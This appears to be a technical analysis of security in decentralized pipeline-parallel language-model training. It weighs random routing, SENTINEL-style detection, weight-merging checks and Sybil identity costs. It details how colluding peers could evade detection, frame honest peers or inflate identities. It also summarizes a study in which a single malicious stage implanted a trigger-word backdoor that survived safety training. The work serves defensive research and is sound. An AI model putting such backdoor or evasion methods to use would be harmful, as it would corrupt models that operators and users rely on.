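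Every peer that SENTINEL flagged in this setting was malicious. It found 75% of the attackers when they tampered only with gradients, and 67% when some tampered with activations. Dolatabadi and colleagues attribute the misses to attacks too weak to disrupt training. SENTINEL found 89% of the attackers in a mixed attack on a fixed grid with the same data compression and proportion of attackers, and 97% of the peers it flagged there were malicious. The mix of attacks and the length of training differed, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of routing, but it gives no sign that random routing made detection more sensitive.

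CLASP has not had a comparable test. Quinque and colleagues left it out of IOTA's first release, planned to add it once the system was stable, and promised a fuller demonstration with reproducible code. At launch, IOTA relied on recomputation instead. A validator picks a miner at random, repeats part of its work and compares the results. Miners do not know when a validator is watching.

IOTA's documentation has since changed to describe another approach. Macrocosmos' *Scoring, Rewards & Kicking* says that validators score each miner's activations on several checks, including consistency over time and agreement with other miners on the same layer. The page does not mention path losses or CLASP. It says that scoring covers only the forward pass, which leaves the gradients unchecked. Comparing miners on the same layer works only if most of them are honest, so it brings back the problem of stage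 capture that path losses might have avoided.

### Can the operator trust the recorded losses?

Quinque and colleagues explicitly assume that nobody can tamper with the recorded losses. But in IOTA, miners in the last layer compute those losses, so a malicious one could report low losses to protect its accomplices or high losses to discredit an honest miner.

Random routing limits how well an accomplice can hide a cheat. On a fixed grid, an accomplice at the end of the row could make a cheat earlier in the row look normal by subtracting 0.45 from every loss. If paths are random and two of the eight replicas at the last stage are malicious, those two receive only a quarter of the cheat's microbatches. To bring the cheat's average back to normal, they would have to subtract 1.8 from each of those losses and report about 3.15, when honest losses are around 4.5 with a standard deviation of 0.2.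 An operator who checked individual losses as well as averages would notice.

Quinque and colleagues propose frequent spot checks and having several miners compute the same loss. Alternatively, miners could submit their highest-scoring predictions for each next word, and a validator could recompute the loss from them. This would confirm that the loss matches the predictions, but not that the model produced them. The miner needs the correct next words to compute the loss, so it could invent predictions that give whatever loss it wants. An operator can satisfy CLASP's assumption by running the last stage itself, though this concentrates the untrusted peers in the remaining stages.

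### Can malicious peers coordinate across stages?

The other assumption is that miners in different layers do not coordinate. Quinque and colleagues argue that a miner sees only the activations of adjacent layers, which reveal little, and is penalised if it requests activations without processing them, so it cannot collect data that would help it imitate honest work. This is reasonable for miners who do not know each other, but a Sybil attacker owns all of its identities and can pool everything they see without using the training network.

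With that knowledge, an attacker could direct suspicion at an honest peer. Suppose that four of the eight replicas at stage 6 are malicious, and that they tamper with a microbatch only if a particular honest peer handled it at stage 5. Half of that peer's microbatches go to the attackers, so its average loss rises by half of Δ. Each attacker receives only an eighth of its work from the victim, so its average loss rises by an eighth of Δ. With the toy model's numbers, the victim's average loss is 0.225 above normal and each attacker's is 0.056 above, so a rule that removed the worst outlier would remove the victim. Two malicious replicas would be enough to make the victim look worse than either of them.

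To do this, the attackers must know who handled the previous stage. They would know if peers sent data directly to each other, as in the version of Agora without trainers. An operator-run trainer that relays the data can withhold the sender's identity, although an attacker might still recognise a victim by other means, such as timing. An operator could also compare losses across pairs of peers. The victim's losses would be normal whenever its successor was honest, which would point to the four replicas at stage 6. But each pair appears together an eighth as often as a single peer appears, so this takes about eight times as much data.

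### Random pairs for merging weights

IOTA also uses randomness in a part of training that does not involve paths, when the miners of a layer occasionally merge their separately trained weights into one average. To avoid making a central server download everyone's weights, Quinque and colleagues divide the work among the miners and have each part done twice.

A layer with N miners has N(N − 1)/2 possible pairs. The system cuts the weights into that many pieces and randomly assigns each piece to a different pair. Both members of the pair download the piece from all N miners, average it and upload the result, so two honest members produce the same result. With 50 miners, there are 1,225 pieces, and each miner handles 49, one with each other miner.

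If k miners collude, the share of pieces for which both members are colluders is

k(k − 1) / (N(N − 1)).

With 10 colluders among 50 miners, 45 of 1,225 pieces, or 3.7%, go to two colluders, who can falsify them without producing conflicting results. Another 400 pieces, or 33%, go to one colluder and one honest miner, and tampering there produces two conflicting results. The share that goes to two colluders is close to f², the probability that two neighbours on a path are malicious, because both cases pair peers at random.

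The same expression gives the share of pieces lost if k miners disconnect, since a piece is lost only if both of its miners disconnect. Quinque and colleagues count the surviving pieces correctly, but their printed formula for the percentage of valid pieces reduces to k(k − 1)/(N(N − 1)), which is the share of lost pieces. For 10 failures among 50 miners, it gives 3.7% instead of the correct 96.3%. Their statement that over 99% of weights survive a 10% failure rate agrees with the corrected formula.

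Two conflicting results do not by themselves show which miner is lying, so IOTA compares all pairs. *Detection and Mitigation of Byzantine Attacks in Distributed Training* (2022) explains the principle for data-parallel training. Two workers are linked if they agree on every task they share. Honest workers always agree with each other, so if q of K workers are malicious, the honest ones form a fully linked group of K − q. A worker with fewer than K − q − 1 links therefore cannot be honest. In an example from Quinque and colleagues with 50 miners, the 10 deceptive ones are easy to see in a chart of who agrees with whom.

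Colluders can exploit this method too. If each of the 10 falsifies only the piece it shares with one particular honest miner, that miner has 10 disagreements and each colluder has one. The largest fully linked group would contain the colluders and exclude their victim. IOTA makes this difficult by telling miners only which pieces they have to merge, without naming their partners. The colluders can still compare their own lists to find the 3.7% of pieces that they control. They might also learn more by uploading late, since IOTA keeps everyone's uploads in a globally accessible database.

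If the system drew new pairs for every merge, the colluders' 3.7% would cover different pieces each time, and after 20 merges they would have controlled about 53% of the layer's weights at least once. Giving each piece to three miners instead of two would cut their share per merge to 0.6%, but each miner's downloads for averaging would grow from two to three times the size of the layer's weights.

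A validator can check the averages itself, which takes far less computation than repeating a miner's training. All the inputs are in the database, so it can recompute disputed pieces and a random sample of the others. It would then know who lied even in a small layer, where the pairing method alone may fail. For example, if four of eight miners collude, they control 21% of the pieces, and the honest and malicious groups are the same size.

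## The case that random routing spreads the harm

Random routing makes it harder for two accomplices to work together, but easier for a single malicious peer to reach honest ones. Dolatabadi and colleagues also warn that the checks meant to catch malicious peers may remove honest ones instead.

### How many peers one cheat can reach

Suppose one malicious peer serves stage 6 of the 128-peer run and corrupts every microbatch it handles. On a fixed grid, this affects 15 honest peers: one in each of the ten later stages, which receives the false activations, and one in each of the five earlier stages, which receives the resulting bad gradients. Under uniform random routing, all 120 peers in the other stages are exposed. Each microbatch has a 1 in 64 chance of passing through both the malicious peer and a given peer in another stage, so the chance that the given peer handles at least one corrupted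 microbatch in a single update of 128 microbatches is 1 − (63/64)<sup>128</sup>, or 87%. After two updates it is 98%.

| One cheat, one update | Fixed grid | Uniform random routing |
|---|---|---|
| Corrupted microbatches | 16 | 16 on average, usually 12 to 20 |
| Honest peers in other stages that handle them | 15 | about 104 |
| Corrupted share of such a peer's work | 100% | about an eighth |
| Peers affected in the next update | the same 15 | a new draw |

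Weighted routing can make this worse. In Agora, as Avraham and colleagues describe it, trainers time each peer's responses and send more work to the faster peers. A peer that returns made-up numbers can skip the computation and respond sooner. If it were twice as fast as the seven honest peers in its stage, it would receive two-ninths of the stage's microbatches instead of an eighth.

### How honest peers get the blame

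An error too small for a check to notice at stage 6 can grow as it passes through later layers and cross the detection threshold at, say, stage 9, where the check flags an honest peer. Dolatabadi and colleagues call this the cascading effect. On a fixed grid, the error always arrives at the same replica of stage 9, so at worst the operator wrongly removes the peers of one row. Under random routing, it reaches all eight replicas over time.

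SENTINEL bans a peer after five moderate violations. In the example, an honest peer at stage 9 handles 16 microbatches per update, two of which will have passed through the cheating peer. If each of those counts as a violation, the honest peer reaches the limit after two or three updates. SENTINEL forgives one violation after 100 clean steps in a row, but a peer that receives a bad microbatch one time in eight will almost never have that many. A single attacking identity could therefore get all eight honest replicas of stage 9 banned within a few updates, which would leave the stage empty and stop the pipeline.

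Two safeguards could limit this harm. First, a trainer that detects corruption at its source can mark the microbatch as tainted and avoid flagging later peers, so the danger comes only from errors that initially go undetected. Second, SENTINEL treats the anomaly as a natural shift in the data if more than half of a stage looks suspicious in the same step. That rule suits a verifier that observes all eight replicas at once, but a SWARM trainer observes only one at a time, and the trainer pseudocode that Dolatabadi and colleagues publish omits it.

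They also warn that an undetected cheat will eventually distort SENTINEL's running averages on all 32 trainers, which may then flag every honest peer in the cheat's stage. This seems unlikely with a single cheat. Dolatabadi and colleagues prove that if a share γ of a stage's replicas adds an error of size ε, the average shifts by at most γε, which is ε/8 for one replica in eight. The honest replicas are then at most ε/8 from the average and the cheat is at least 7ε/8 from it, so a threshold loose enough to pass the cheat should also pass the honest peers.

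Several malicious peers in one stage are more dangerous under random routing than the proof suggests, because the proof assumes that the verifier averages all eight replicas at every step. A SWARM trainer updates its average from one replica at a time. With the decay rate of 0.9 that Dolatabadi and colleagues chose for activations, the newest result has a weight of 10%, the one before it 9%, and so on. If three of eight replicas are malicious, their results make up 37.5% of the weight on average, with a standard deviation of about 11 percentage points. By a normal approximation, malicious peers contribute more than half of the weight in a given trainer's average about 13% of the time, even though the stage has an honest majority. This applies only to false results that pass the check, since SENTINEL leaves flagged ones out of the average.

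A slower average would largely fix this. With a decay rate of 0.99, the malicious share would exceed half well under 0.1% of the time. SENTINEL still caught every attacker at that setting on a fixed grid, although 10% of the peers it flagged were honest.

Mass false accusations can also happen on a fixed grid. In a test with a 1.2-billion-parameter model, some peers sent activations from 100 steps earlier. SENTINEL caught all of them, but only 37.5% of the peers it flagged were malicious. Since 37.5% of the peers in each attacked stage were malicious, it must have flagged as many peers as those stages contained. The final validation loss was 3.774, against 3.723 without an attack, so the harm to the model was small.

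### The live test on 128 machines

SENTINEL's trial under random routing, run on 128 machines rented from Amazon Web Services, is the only direct evidence on whether such routing spreads the harm. Three of the eight replicas (37.5%) were malicious in every stage except the first and the last two. Cost limited the run to 2,500 steps, and the attackers started at random times within it.

In one version, the attackers tampered only with gradients and acted independently. In the other, some tampered with activations, and 15% of the attackers acted together. Without checks, the attacks disrupted training. With SENTINEL, training did not diverge. SENTINEL flagged no honest peers, but it missed a quarter of the attackers in the first version and a third in the second.

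The wave of false accusations therefore did not occur in the final test. However, Dolatabadi and colleagues say that while building the system they learned how important carefully calibrated thresholds are for removing "abundant false positives", which they attribute to random routing combined with the cascading effect. They do not report how many honest peers the system flagged before calibration, and they leave the matter to future work. They also did not test a fixed grid under the same conditions. The spreading effect is plausible, and they observed it, but nobody has measured it.

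The trainers synchronised their averages only once, at the end of the warm-up period, yet their averages and thresholds remained similar throughout the run. This is evidence against the concern that trainers will disagree about what is normal.

If SENTINEL missed a third of the 39 malicious peers, and the missed peers were spread evenly over the attacked stages, each of those stages kept one attacker among its six remaining peers. A random path through the 13 stages would then meet at least one attacker 91% of the time (1 − (5/6)<sup>13</sup>). Training held up anyway, which supports the view of Dolatabadi and colleagues that the missed attacks were weak. A run of 2,500 steps is too short to show whether weak attacks add up over months. In fixed-grid tests of 30,000 steps, the validation loss with SENTINEL ended 0.003 to 0.097 above that of a clean run.

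### The same number of bad microbatches on either wiring

Random routing does not increase the expected number of corrupted microbatches if the operator places peers at random. Suppose two peers in different stages cheat. On a fixed grid, they share a row with probability 1/8 and touch 12.5% of microbatches; otherwise they touch 25%, so the average is 23.4%. Under random routing, the expected share is 1 − (7/8)<sup>2</sup>, which is also 23.4%. On the grid, the initial placement determines which rows are bad for the whole run, whereas random routing corrupts roughly the same share of microbatches in every update and spreads the damage over all the peers.

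An attacker who can choose its positions may do more damage on the grid than under random routing. On the grid, eight identities in eight different stages touch 12.5% of microbatches if they all sit in one row, and 100% if each sits in a different row. With random routing, they touch 66% in both cases.

The grid also quickly stops containing damage as the number of malicious peers grows, because each row has 16 peers, one for each stage. If the operator places peers at random, six malicious peers out of 128, or about 5%, will spoil 4.5 of the eight rows on average.

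Even then, some of the damage spreads to other rows when replicas reconcile their weights. In SWARM, errors from one row reach all the others at each update. Agora's partial averaging takes 400 steps to cover all the weights, so a fixed grid would contain damage for longer there than in SWARM.

### When dilution helps and when it hurts

If replicas average their gradients, it hardly matters which replicas handle the bad microbatches. The average over 128 microbatches, 16 of them bad, is the same whether one replica handled all 16 or each of eight replicas handled two. Routing matters only if a later step treats large and small errors differently.

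Robust averaging is such a step, and its effect depends on where the operator applies it. Rules such as Krum compare whole replicas. On a fixed grid with one bad row, each stage has one replica with an entirely corrupted gradient and seven clean ones, which is the easiest case for such a rule. Under random routing, each of the eight replicas has a gradient one-eighth corrupted, so none stands out. Dolatabadi and colleagues tested Krum and Bulyan only on a fixed grid, so their good results may not carry over to random routing.

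Random routing is the better defence, however, if each replica discards outliers among its own microbatches before averaging them. Under random routing, a replica has about 14 good microbatches to compare with the two bad ones. In a grid, a replica in the bad row has 16 bad microbatches and no good ones to compare them with.

Dilution also helps if harm grows faster than the share of corrupted data. The early experiments by Lu and colleagues suggest that it does. They fine-tuned two models on three datasets with two kinds of tampering, for 12 combinations. When the attacker corrupted 30% of the training steps, perplexity more than doubled in three of the 12 and was lower than the clean model's in seven. At 70%, it rose at least sevenfold in 11 of the 12. Lu and colleagues suggest that the normal steps made up for the bad ones at the lower rate, although overfitting may also have distorted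 the results. If pretraining behaves similarly, it would be better to have eight replicas with 12.5% bad data each than one with 100%. The experiment used a single pipeline with no replicas, so it shows how harm grows over time rather than how it spreads among peers.

Random routing also reduces the harm done by discarding bad work. When a SWARM trainer detects a tainted microbatch, it sends zeros in place of the gradients, so the microbatch contributes nothing to the updates of the peers on that path. Dolatabadi and colleagues note that on a grid, zeros would effectively halt learning in the affected row. In SWARM, the zeros go to a different set of peers each time, and the researchers found that sending them made training more stable.

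Spreading bad microbatches across replicas does harm if a single one can ruin a whole step. In Agora, each replica takes its own step, after scaling down its gradient if it is too large. If one corrupted microbatch produces an enormous gradient, it dominates the total, and the scaled-down step still points in the wrong direction. In the 128-peer example, one cheating peer on a fixed grid would spoil the steps of one replica in each of the other stages. With random routing, it would spoil the steps of about seven of the eight replicas in each of those stages in every update, leaving few good copies for later averaging.

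Small, steady errors are also harder to find once random routing has spread them across the replicas. In one fixed-grid test, attackers flipped the signs of a random 1% of the numbers in their gradients. SENTINEL caught none of them, and the validation loss ended at 3.99 instead of 3.82, which is about 19% higher perplexity. Dolatabadi and colleagues describe the impact of attacks that evade detection as limited, but an operator paying for a long run may disagree. On a grid, an operator might still find such a bias by comparing an affected row with a clean one, but under random routing the replicas of a stage all carry about the same bias, so comparing them does not reveal it.

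### A backdoor from a single stage

Ersoy and colleagues provide the most worrying evidence that damage to one stage can affect the whole model. They split a one-billion-parameter language model into four stages and fine-tuned it on conversations about finance, with an attacker controlling the second stage. After ordinary fine-tuning, the model answered 80% of harmful requests safely. After the attack, it answered only 6% safely when the request contained a secret trigger word. The backdoor still worked about 60% of the time after further safety training.

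The attack barely changed the validation loss. *Backdoor in the Middle*, a summary from Gensyn, the company where the lead researchers work, therefore warns that verification systems based on learning may provide no security against it.

The study does not show that random routing spreads backdoors. Each stage had only one machine, so fixed and random routing were the same, and every microbatch passed through the attacker's machine. The result therefore applies to an attacker who controls a whole stage, which random assignment makes very unlikely. The attacker also knew the weights of the pretrained model being fine-tuned. A run like Agora's trains a model from scratch, so there are no pretrained weights for an attacker to know.

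If honest replicas shared the stage, they might weaken the backdoor, because their own training pulls the averaged weights back. *Your Neighbors Know* (2026), which proposes a way to detect backdoors when nodes each train a complete model and exchange updates, notes that merging all the updates an attacker receives is known to weaken its backdoor. But averaging also puts part of the attacker's change into every honest copy. Nobody has published a test of which effect is stronger in a pipeline, or of whether robust averaging would detect the change.

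### Whether more observers make up for the spread

Random routing lets more trainers observe each peer, which its defenders count as an advantage, but it does not by itself produce more evidence. A peer in the 128-peer run handles 16 microbatches per update with or without random routing, which only divides them among more trainers. Each of the 32 trainers sends out four microbatches per update, so it meets a given peer once every two updates on average. If each trainer kept its own count, it would need about ten updates to record five violations, and by then the peer would have corrupted 160 microbatches. With SENTINEL's shared count, a peer that cheats on every microbatch and is always detected reaches five violations after five microbatches. But false alarms from different trainers also add up in the shared count, so a few can get an honest peer banned.

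Research on training without a central server gives some support for pooling judgements. The method in *Your Neighbors Know* requires several neighbours to confirm a suspicion and assumes that every node has enough honest neighbours to do so. In *Backdoor Mitigation in Decentralized LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026), nodes exchange adapters, which are small sets of extra weights, and each node excludes a neighbour only after repeated rejections. This method rejected at most 4.7% of honest adapters. It periodically rechecks excluded neighbours so that an honest one can return, whereas SENTINEL's published algorithm has no step for lifting a ban.

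These methods work best if the observers make independent mistakes. In a pipeline under random routing, all the trainers receive results from the same cheat, so their mistakes are likely to be similar, and adding trainers does little to correct them.

The better reply is that random routing shows where an error started. If the output of stage 9 looks wrong only when a particular peer handled stage 6, that peer is the likely source. On a grid, the same two peers always handle those stages together, so the results don't reveal which one caused the error. Trainers choose every path, so they already have the information needed to trace errors this way, but SENTINEL counts each peer's violations regardless of which peers handled the earlier stages.

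How well this works depends on the share of malicious peers, as it does for path losses. Suppose every malicious peer always triggers an alarm somewhere on its path, so that it has alarms on all 16 of its microbatches in an update. If 5% of peers are malicious, an honest peer has alarms on 54% of its microbatches on average, and the chance that it has them on all 16 is about 1 in 20,000, so one update is enough to tell the two apart. If 25% are malicious, that chance rises to 81%.

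## Whether an attacker can buy enough identities

Every calculation so far has taken the attacker's share of peers, f, as given. Random assignment does nothing to lower it, because the draw only distributes the identities that have already joined. If a run has 96 honest peers and an attacker adds s identities, then

f = s / (96 + s).

If there are 96 honest peers, an attacker controls 25% of all peers with 32 fake identities, 50% with 96, and 75% with 288. Under random assignment, the attacker's average share of each stage is the same as its share of all peers.

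Larger stages protect a run only while f is below one half. With 288 fake identities, the run has 384 peers, or 24 replicas for each of 16 stages, and the attacker has a more than 99% chance of holding at least half of any given stage. Adding replicas while keeping the same proportion of fake identities would raise that chance further.

Something other than the random draw therefore has to limit the number of identities. In *Beyond Identity Creation*, Maleki, Sainz and colleagues (2026) found that one laptop core can keep about 80,000 identities active if each only has to sign a message every two seconds to count as present.

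### Douceur's result

*The Sybil Attack* (Douceur, 2002) distinguishes entities, the parties that exist, from identities, the names they present. A peer receives only messages, so it cannot see how many machines or owners are behind them. To learn whether two identities belong to different entities, it can ask a trusted agency, run its own tests, or rely on other peers to vouch for them. The paper proves four lemmas about how the last two methods can fail without such an agency.

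A test of whether two identities are separate has to demand something that one entity could not do alone, such as solving two hard puzzles at once. But an entity with ρ times the resources of the weakest acceptable participant can pass as ρ participants. Snewin, in *Pluralis' Multi-party Training Stack*, an account of Pluralis Research's 2025 run Node0, rates an Nvidia T4 at about 8.1 trillion operations per second and an RTX 3090 at 35.6 trillion. If a T4 can pass the test, an attacker with 32 RTX 3090s can support about 140 identities. In a network with 96 honest peers, the attacker would then hold 59% of the identities, compared with 25% if each GPU supported only one.

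The tests also have to be simultaneous. If a peer tests newcomers one at a time, a single machine can pass the test under one identity, free its resources and pass again under the next, without limit.

If peers accept any identity that q accepted identities vouch for, a group of q accepted attackers can vouch for as many fakes as it likes. Even one weak attacker can get several identities accepted if honest vouchers test at different times. For example, with 96 honest peers and q = 12, it can use the same machine to present a different identity to each of eight groups of 12, and every peer will then accept all eight.

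Douceur concluded that a large system without a central authority cannot meet the conditions for reliably testing whether identities are distinct, which include nearly equal resources for all participants. A training run is an easier case because it usually has an operator who can act as the authority, and because the heavy computation its peers already have to do can serve as a continuous test.

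An operator's approval gives little protection, though, if the operator does not know who is applying. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* points out that certification works only if the authority gives each entity exactly one identity. Douceur warned about systems whose designers rely on an outside authority without realising it, for example by treating each internet address as a separate party.

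### What an identity costs if it must do a stage's work

Suppose every identity must do one stage replica's full share of the computation, which keeps one GPU busy all the time. An attacker with 32 GPUs can register 320 keys, but each identity can then do only a tenth of the required work, so the operator can drop them. The attacker therefore does best with one identity per GPU, which makes f equal to its share of the run's computing power.

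The table gives the attacker's share against 96 honest GPUs. It uses Dolatabadi and colleagues' estimate of $1.21 an hour for a machine that holds a stage. The last column assumes that the test is lax enough for one GPU to support four identities.

| GPUs the attacker rents | Cost per day | Share, one identity per GPU | Share, four identities per GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | $232 | 7.7% | 25% |
| 32 | $929 | 25% | 57% |
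| 96 | $2,788 | 50% | 80% |

Even a strict test does not make an attack expensive. An attacker with 25% of the peers in the 128-peer run captures at least one stage in 91% of random draws, for less than $1,000 a day. The cost grows with the size of the run, because controlling a quarter of the peers takes a third as much computing power as all the honest peers have combined.

The last column is an example of identity amortization, as Maleki, Sainz and colleagues (2026) use the term in *Identity Amortization*. If a resource costs K and can support m identities, and each identity also costs c, then g identities cost K⌈g/m⌉ + gc, where ⌈g/m⌉ is g/m rounded up, instead of the g(K + c) that the designer assumed. Using published prices for phone-verified accounts, they found that the usual estimate overstates an attacker's costs by a factor of 1.6 to 4.3. They also modelled a rule change in Tor,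 a network that hides its users' locations by passing traffic through volunteers' servers. In their model, raising the limit from two servers per internet address to eight cut the cost of reaching a quarter of one important group of servers by 8% to 72%, depending on the relative prices of addresses and servers.

In pipeline training, one GPU might serve several identities in three ways.

An attacker can split one GPU's time between several identities if the work required of each leaves the GPU idle part of the time. In Agora's five middle stages, average GPU use was between 42% and 50%, because Avraham and colleagues kept spare capacity there to absorb departures. If each identity has to do only as much as the average contributor did, one such GPU could run two. Memory is not a major obstacle, since Agora requires 24 gigabytes and the RTX PRO 6000 cards that some contributors used have 96.

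Agora's trainers send slower peers less work, so an identity with a tenth of a GPU would stay in the run and receive about a tenth as many microbatches as one with a full GPU. It would still count as a full replica wherever the defence counts all replicas equally, as the honest-majority condition does. Agora's weight averaging handles this better because it weights each replica by the number of samples it has processed. However, in the published algorithm each peer counts its own samples, so the operator would have to check the counts against the trainers' records.

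In ordinary training, an attacker can rarely do one computation for several identities, because each microbatch goes to only one replica per stage. This becomes possible when an operator gives two replicas the same task to compare their answers, since an attacker who owns both needs to do the task only once. Random assignment limits this because identities in different stages cannot share work, and an attacker with 32 identities spread over 16 stages has an average of only two in each.

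An attacker can also skip work that honest peers repeat. Agora's peers run each forward pass a second time when the gradient comes back. As a rule of thumb, a backward pass takes about twice as much compute as a forward pass, so an honest peer does the equivalent of four forward passes per microbatch. An attacker with spare memory can keep the activations and do the equivalent of three.

A check that flags results far from a running average will not catch a peer that returns that average instead of doing the computation. An attacker could estimate the average from the work of one honest identity in the stage. Dolatabadi and colleagues found that temporarily replacing submitted results with running averages had no visible effect on training, so the peer's effect on training might not expose it either.

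Recomputing a random sample of results would expose an attacker who runs more identities than its hardware can support. If a peer does a fraction q of its work honestly, it passes k random checks with probability q<sup>k</sup>. To run ten identities on one GPU, an attacker has to skip 90% of each identity's work, so each identity has only a one in a thousand chance of passing three checks. A saboteur who corrupts 2% of its microbatches is much harder to catch, so detecting sabotage takes far more samples than detecting skipped work.

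### Identities that have to keep paying

In *Beyond Identity Creation*, Maleki and colleagues argue that the cost of keeping an identity matters more than the cost of creating it, because an attacker can spread a one-time cost over as many periods as it likes. They therefore require that keeping s identities active for T periods cost at least sT/A, where the unit is an honest participant's cost for one identity in one period and A is the attacker's advantage, for example from faster hardware.

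Four conditions together are provably enough. Each piece of work must serve only one identity in one period, and nobody may be able to do it in advance. All identities must face the same deadline. Faster hardware must shorten the work by at most a factor of A. Doing several pieces together must not save anything.

By these standards, stage work is a decent but imperfect test. Processing a microbatch normally counts as work for only one identity, and peers cannot do it early because the weights change with every update. But microbatches arrive at different times, so a GPU can do one identity's work while another is idle. GPUs also process several microbatches more efficiently together than one by one. Agora's peers merge waiting requests for this reason, and an attacker could merge the requests sent to all its identities in a stage.

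Maleki and colleagues propose a puzzle that meets all four conditions. Solving it takes a minimum time however many processors work on it. In their measurements, one processor core could keep one identity active per period. This limits how many identities an attacker can run at once, but the processor time costs less than one cent per identity per month. A GPU machine at $1.21 an hour costs about $870 a month, so an operator who can verify stage work can set a far more expensive test.

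*Unextractable Protocol Models* (2026), which aims to stop anyone from stealing a model by collecting all its stages, assumes such a test. Each participant has to prove that it has at least one machine able to run a stage, and the protocol places machines at random. The paper also considers confining all of a participant's machines to one stage. That would make theft harder, but it would let a saboteur concentrate enough machines there to capture the stage. The operator would also need to know which machines have the same owner.

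### Earning trust through checked gradients

*Secure Distributed Training at Scale* (Gorbunov, Borzunov et al., 2022) describes a way to make newcomers prove their computing power by doing training work. It is part of a method for data-parallel training in which every peer has access to all the data. In each step, peers publish a hash of their gradients, which commits them to the result. A shared random draw then picks some peers as validators, who recompute other peers' gradients instead of computing their own.

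A newcomer goes through the following steps:

1. It starts with an empty public record and the status "untrusted". It computes gradients like everyone else, but the other peers leave them out of the average and use them only to check the newcomer. It may not average other peers' gradients or act as a validator.
2. For every gradient, it writes the hash to its record and signs it.
3. Randomly chosen validators recompute some of these gradients. They either approve the entry or accuse the newcomer. After an accusation, all other peers recompute the gradient and ban whichever side was wrong.
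4. The newcomer becomes trusted once it has reported gradients without a gap for long enough to collect T approvals.
5. It has to continue reporting. One missing or false hash leads to a ban.

If t peers are trusted, the run considers at most t/2 untrusted peers at a time and queues the rest. This keeps a flood of newcomers from overwhelming the validators.

The argument that this ties influence to computing power is short. Suppose an attacker has one GPU and two identities. At each step it computes honestly for identity A with probability p and for identity B otherwise, and submits a made-up hash for the other. A passes T checks with probability p<sup>T</sup> and B with probability (1 − p)<sup>T</sup>, so the expected number of trusted identities is

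p<sup>T</sup> + (1 − p)<sup>T</sup>.

If T is greater than one, the attacker can expect the most trusted identities by putting the whole GPU behind one identity (p = 0 or 1). With T = 10, this gives one trusted identity, while splitting the GPU evenly between two gives an expected 0.002. The chance that both pass is about one in a million. An attacker can keep trying, so Gorbunov and colleagues advise choosing T large enough to make the chance of success negligible.

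A peer needs on average T·n/(k(1 − δ)) steps to collect T approvals from honest validators, where n is the number of peers, k the number of validators per step and δ the malicious share. With 128 peers, 16 validators, a malicious share of 25% and T = 10, that is about 107 steps. Gorbunov and colleagues would usually choose a longer period, so that training can recover from an attack before banned attackers earn trust again. In their experiments, 10% of the training time was more than enough when almost half of the peers were malicious, and 1% was enough when about 20% were. In a 40-day run, 1% is about 10 hours and 10% is four days, which would cost about $12 and $116 per identity at $1.21 an hour.

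Gorbunov and colleagues prove convergence for a fixed group of peers and call the joining rule a heuristic. They note that a malicious validator can approve its target without recomputing anything and use the time saved to support more identities. If validation takes an eighth of all computation, 32 GPUs could support about 36 identities, which raises the attacker's share against 96 honest peers from 25% to 27%.

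The t/2 limit slows down a rich attacker but doesn't stop it. With 96 honest trusted peers, the attacker can bring in 48 identities at once, and when they become trusted it controls a third of the peers. The limit then rises to 72, and after the next round the attacker has 120 of 216 peers, or 56%. Honest newcomers have to wait while the attacker's identities fill the untrusted places.

A period of good behaviour also does not show that a peer will continue to behave well. In *SybilGuard*, Yu (2008) makes this objection to reputation systems in general. Fake identities can behave well at first and attack later, and the damage can far exceed what they contributed. The probation of Gorbunov and colleagues is best understood as a requirement that an attacker do useful work to gain entry.

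### What carries over from whole models to stages

The main argument carries over because it depends only on each identity having its own work to do and being unable to predict which results will be checked. Peers in a stage could keep signed records and lose their place after a false entry. Leaving a newcomer's updates out of the average for a while is also easy, since Agora already does this, as described below.

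Checking a peer's work is harder in pipeline-parallel training than in data-parallel training, where any peer can repeat any gradient because it has the whole model and the public data. Repeating the work of stage 6, for example, takes the weights of stage 6 and the activations that stage 5 produced. An operator-run trainer can supply the activations, but only peers in the same stage hold the weights. SWARM's replicas share the same weights, so their results should agree closely. Agora's replicas drift apart, so a validator's result would differ slightly from an honest peer's. The validator could not compare hashes and would have to accept small differences, so a good guess could pass the check.

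Choosing validators from the same stage also brings back stage capture. If an attacker holds 25% of a data-parallel run, honest peers win every dispute because everyone takes part. With the same share of a pipeline that has eight replicas per stage, the attacker has a 10.7% chance of holding at least half of any given stage. In such a stage, the attacker's identities can approve each other and may block or outvote honest accusers. An operator can avoid this by running the checks on its own machines, but it would need at least one in each stage. Pluralis kept four in each stage open to contributors.

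Newcomers are also hard to quarantine. Peers can ignore an untrusted newcomer's gradient for its own weights, but if the newcomer handles a real microbatch, its activations go on to the next stage and can corrupt the work there. To prevent this, a trainer could send the same microbatch to the newcomer and a trusted replica, compare the results and use only the trusted one. This needs no extra validator, but it wastes the newcomer's work throughout probation. Also, if the "trusted" replica is an accomplice, the attacker can compute the result once and submit it for both.

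### How open runs admit peers

Node0 trained a 7.5-billion-parameter model on more than 1,700 GPUs, and a central service called the Authorizer decided who could join. The Authorizer checked whether a newcomer's machine was running the right software, which Snewin describes as "a weak form of verification" of code integrity. He considers this a stopgap until Pluralis can verify the work of each stage. According to a mirrored copy of the setup instructions, newcomers also needed an access token from Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and Pluralis used the token only for authorisation.

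Avraham and colleagues describe four kinds of check that Agora's Authorizer can make: whether a machine is powerful enough, whether its software is unmodified, whether other peers can reach it, and whether it has an account that Pluralis can ban. None of these tests whether two identities run on different GPUs. Newcomers take the speed test when they join, so one machine could pass it for several identities in turn. Douceur described this weakness in tests that are not simultaneous.

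The account rule comes closest to limiting how many peers one person can run. In Pluralis' *Requirements*, the limit was two active peers per Hugging Face account. Pluralis' *Advanced*, a newer page of the documentation, raises the limit to five and ties each peer's cryptographic key to one account. But the accounts are free. The 2026 run was limited to 60 contributors, so filling every place would have taken 30 accounts under the old rule and 12 under the new one.

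| Check | System | Effect on the number of identities |
|---|---|---|
| Two, later five, active peers per account | Agora | Limits peers per account, but accounts are free |
| At most 60 contributors at a time | Agora | Limits the total, but not the attacker's part of it |
| Minimum memory, bandwidth and latency | Agora | Excludes weak or distant machines, but does not stop identities from sharing one |
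| Unmodified software | Node0, Agora | None |
| Signed credentials | Agora | Keeps out peers that the operator has not admitted |
| Registration fee and limited places | Bittensor | Sets a price, mostly independent of work done |

The limit of 60 changes the calculation of f, because with a fixed number of places, an attacker's identities replace honest ones instead of adding to them. Each of Agora's five open stages had four Pluralis machines and room for about 12 contributors. An attacker therefore needed about 40 of the 60 places to hold half of each open stage, and could not have held a whole stage even with all 60.

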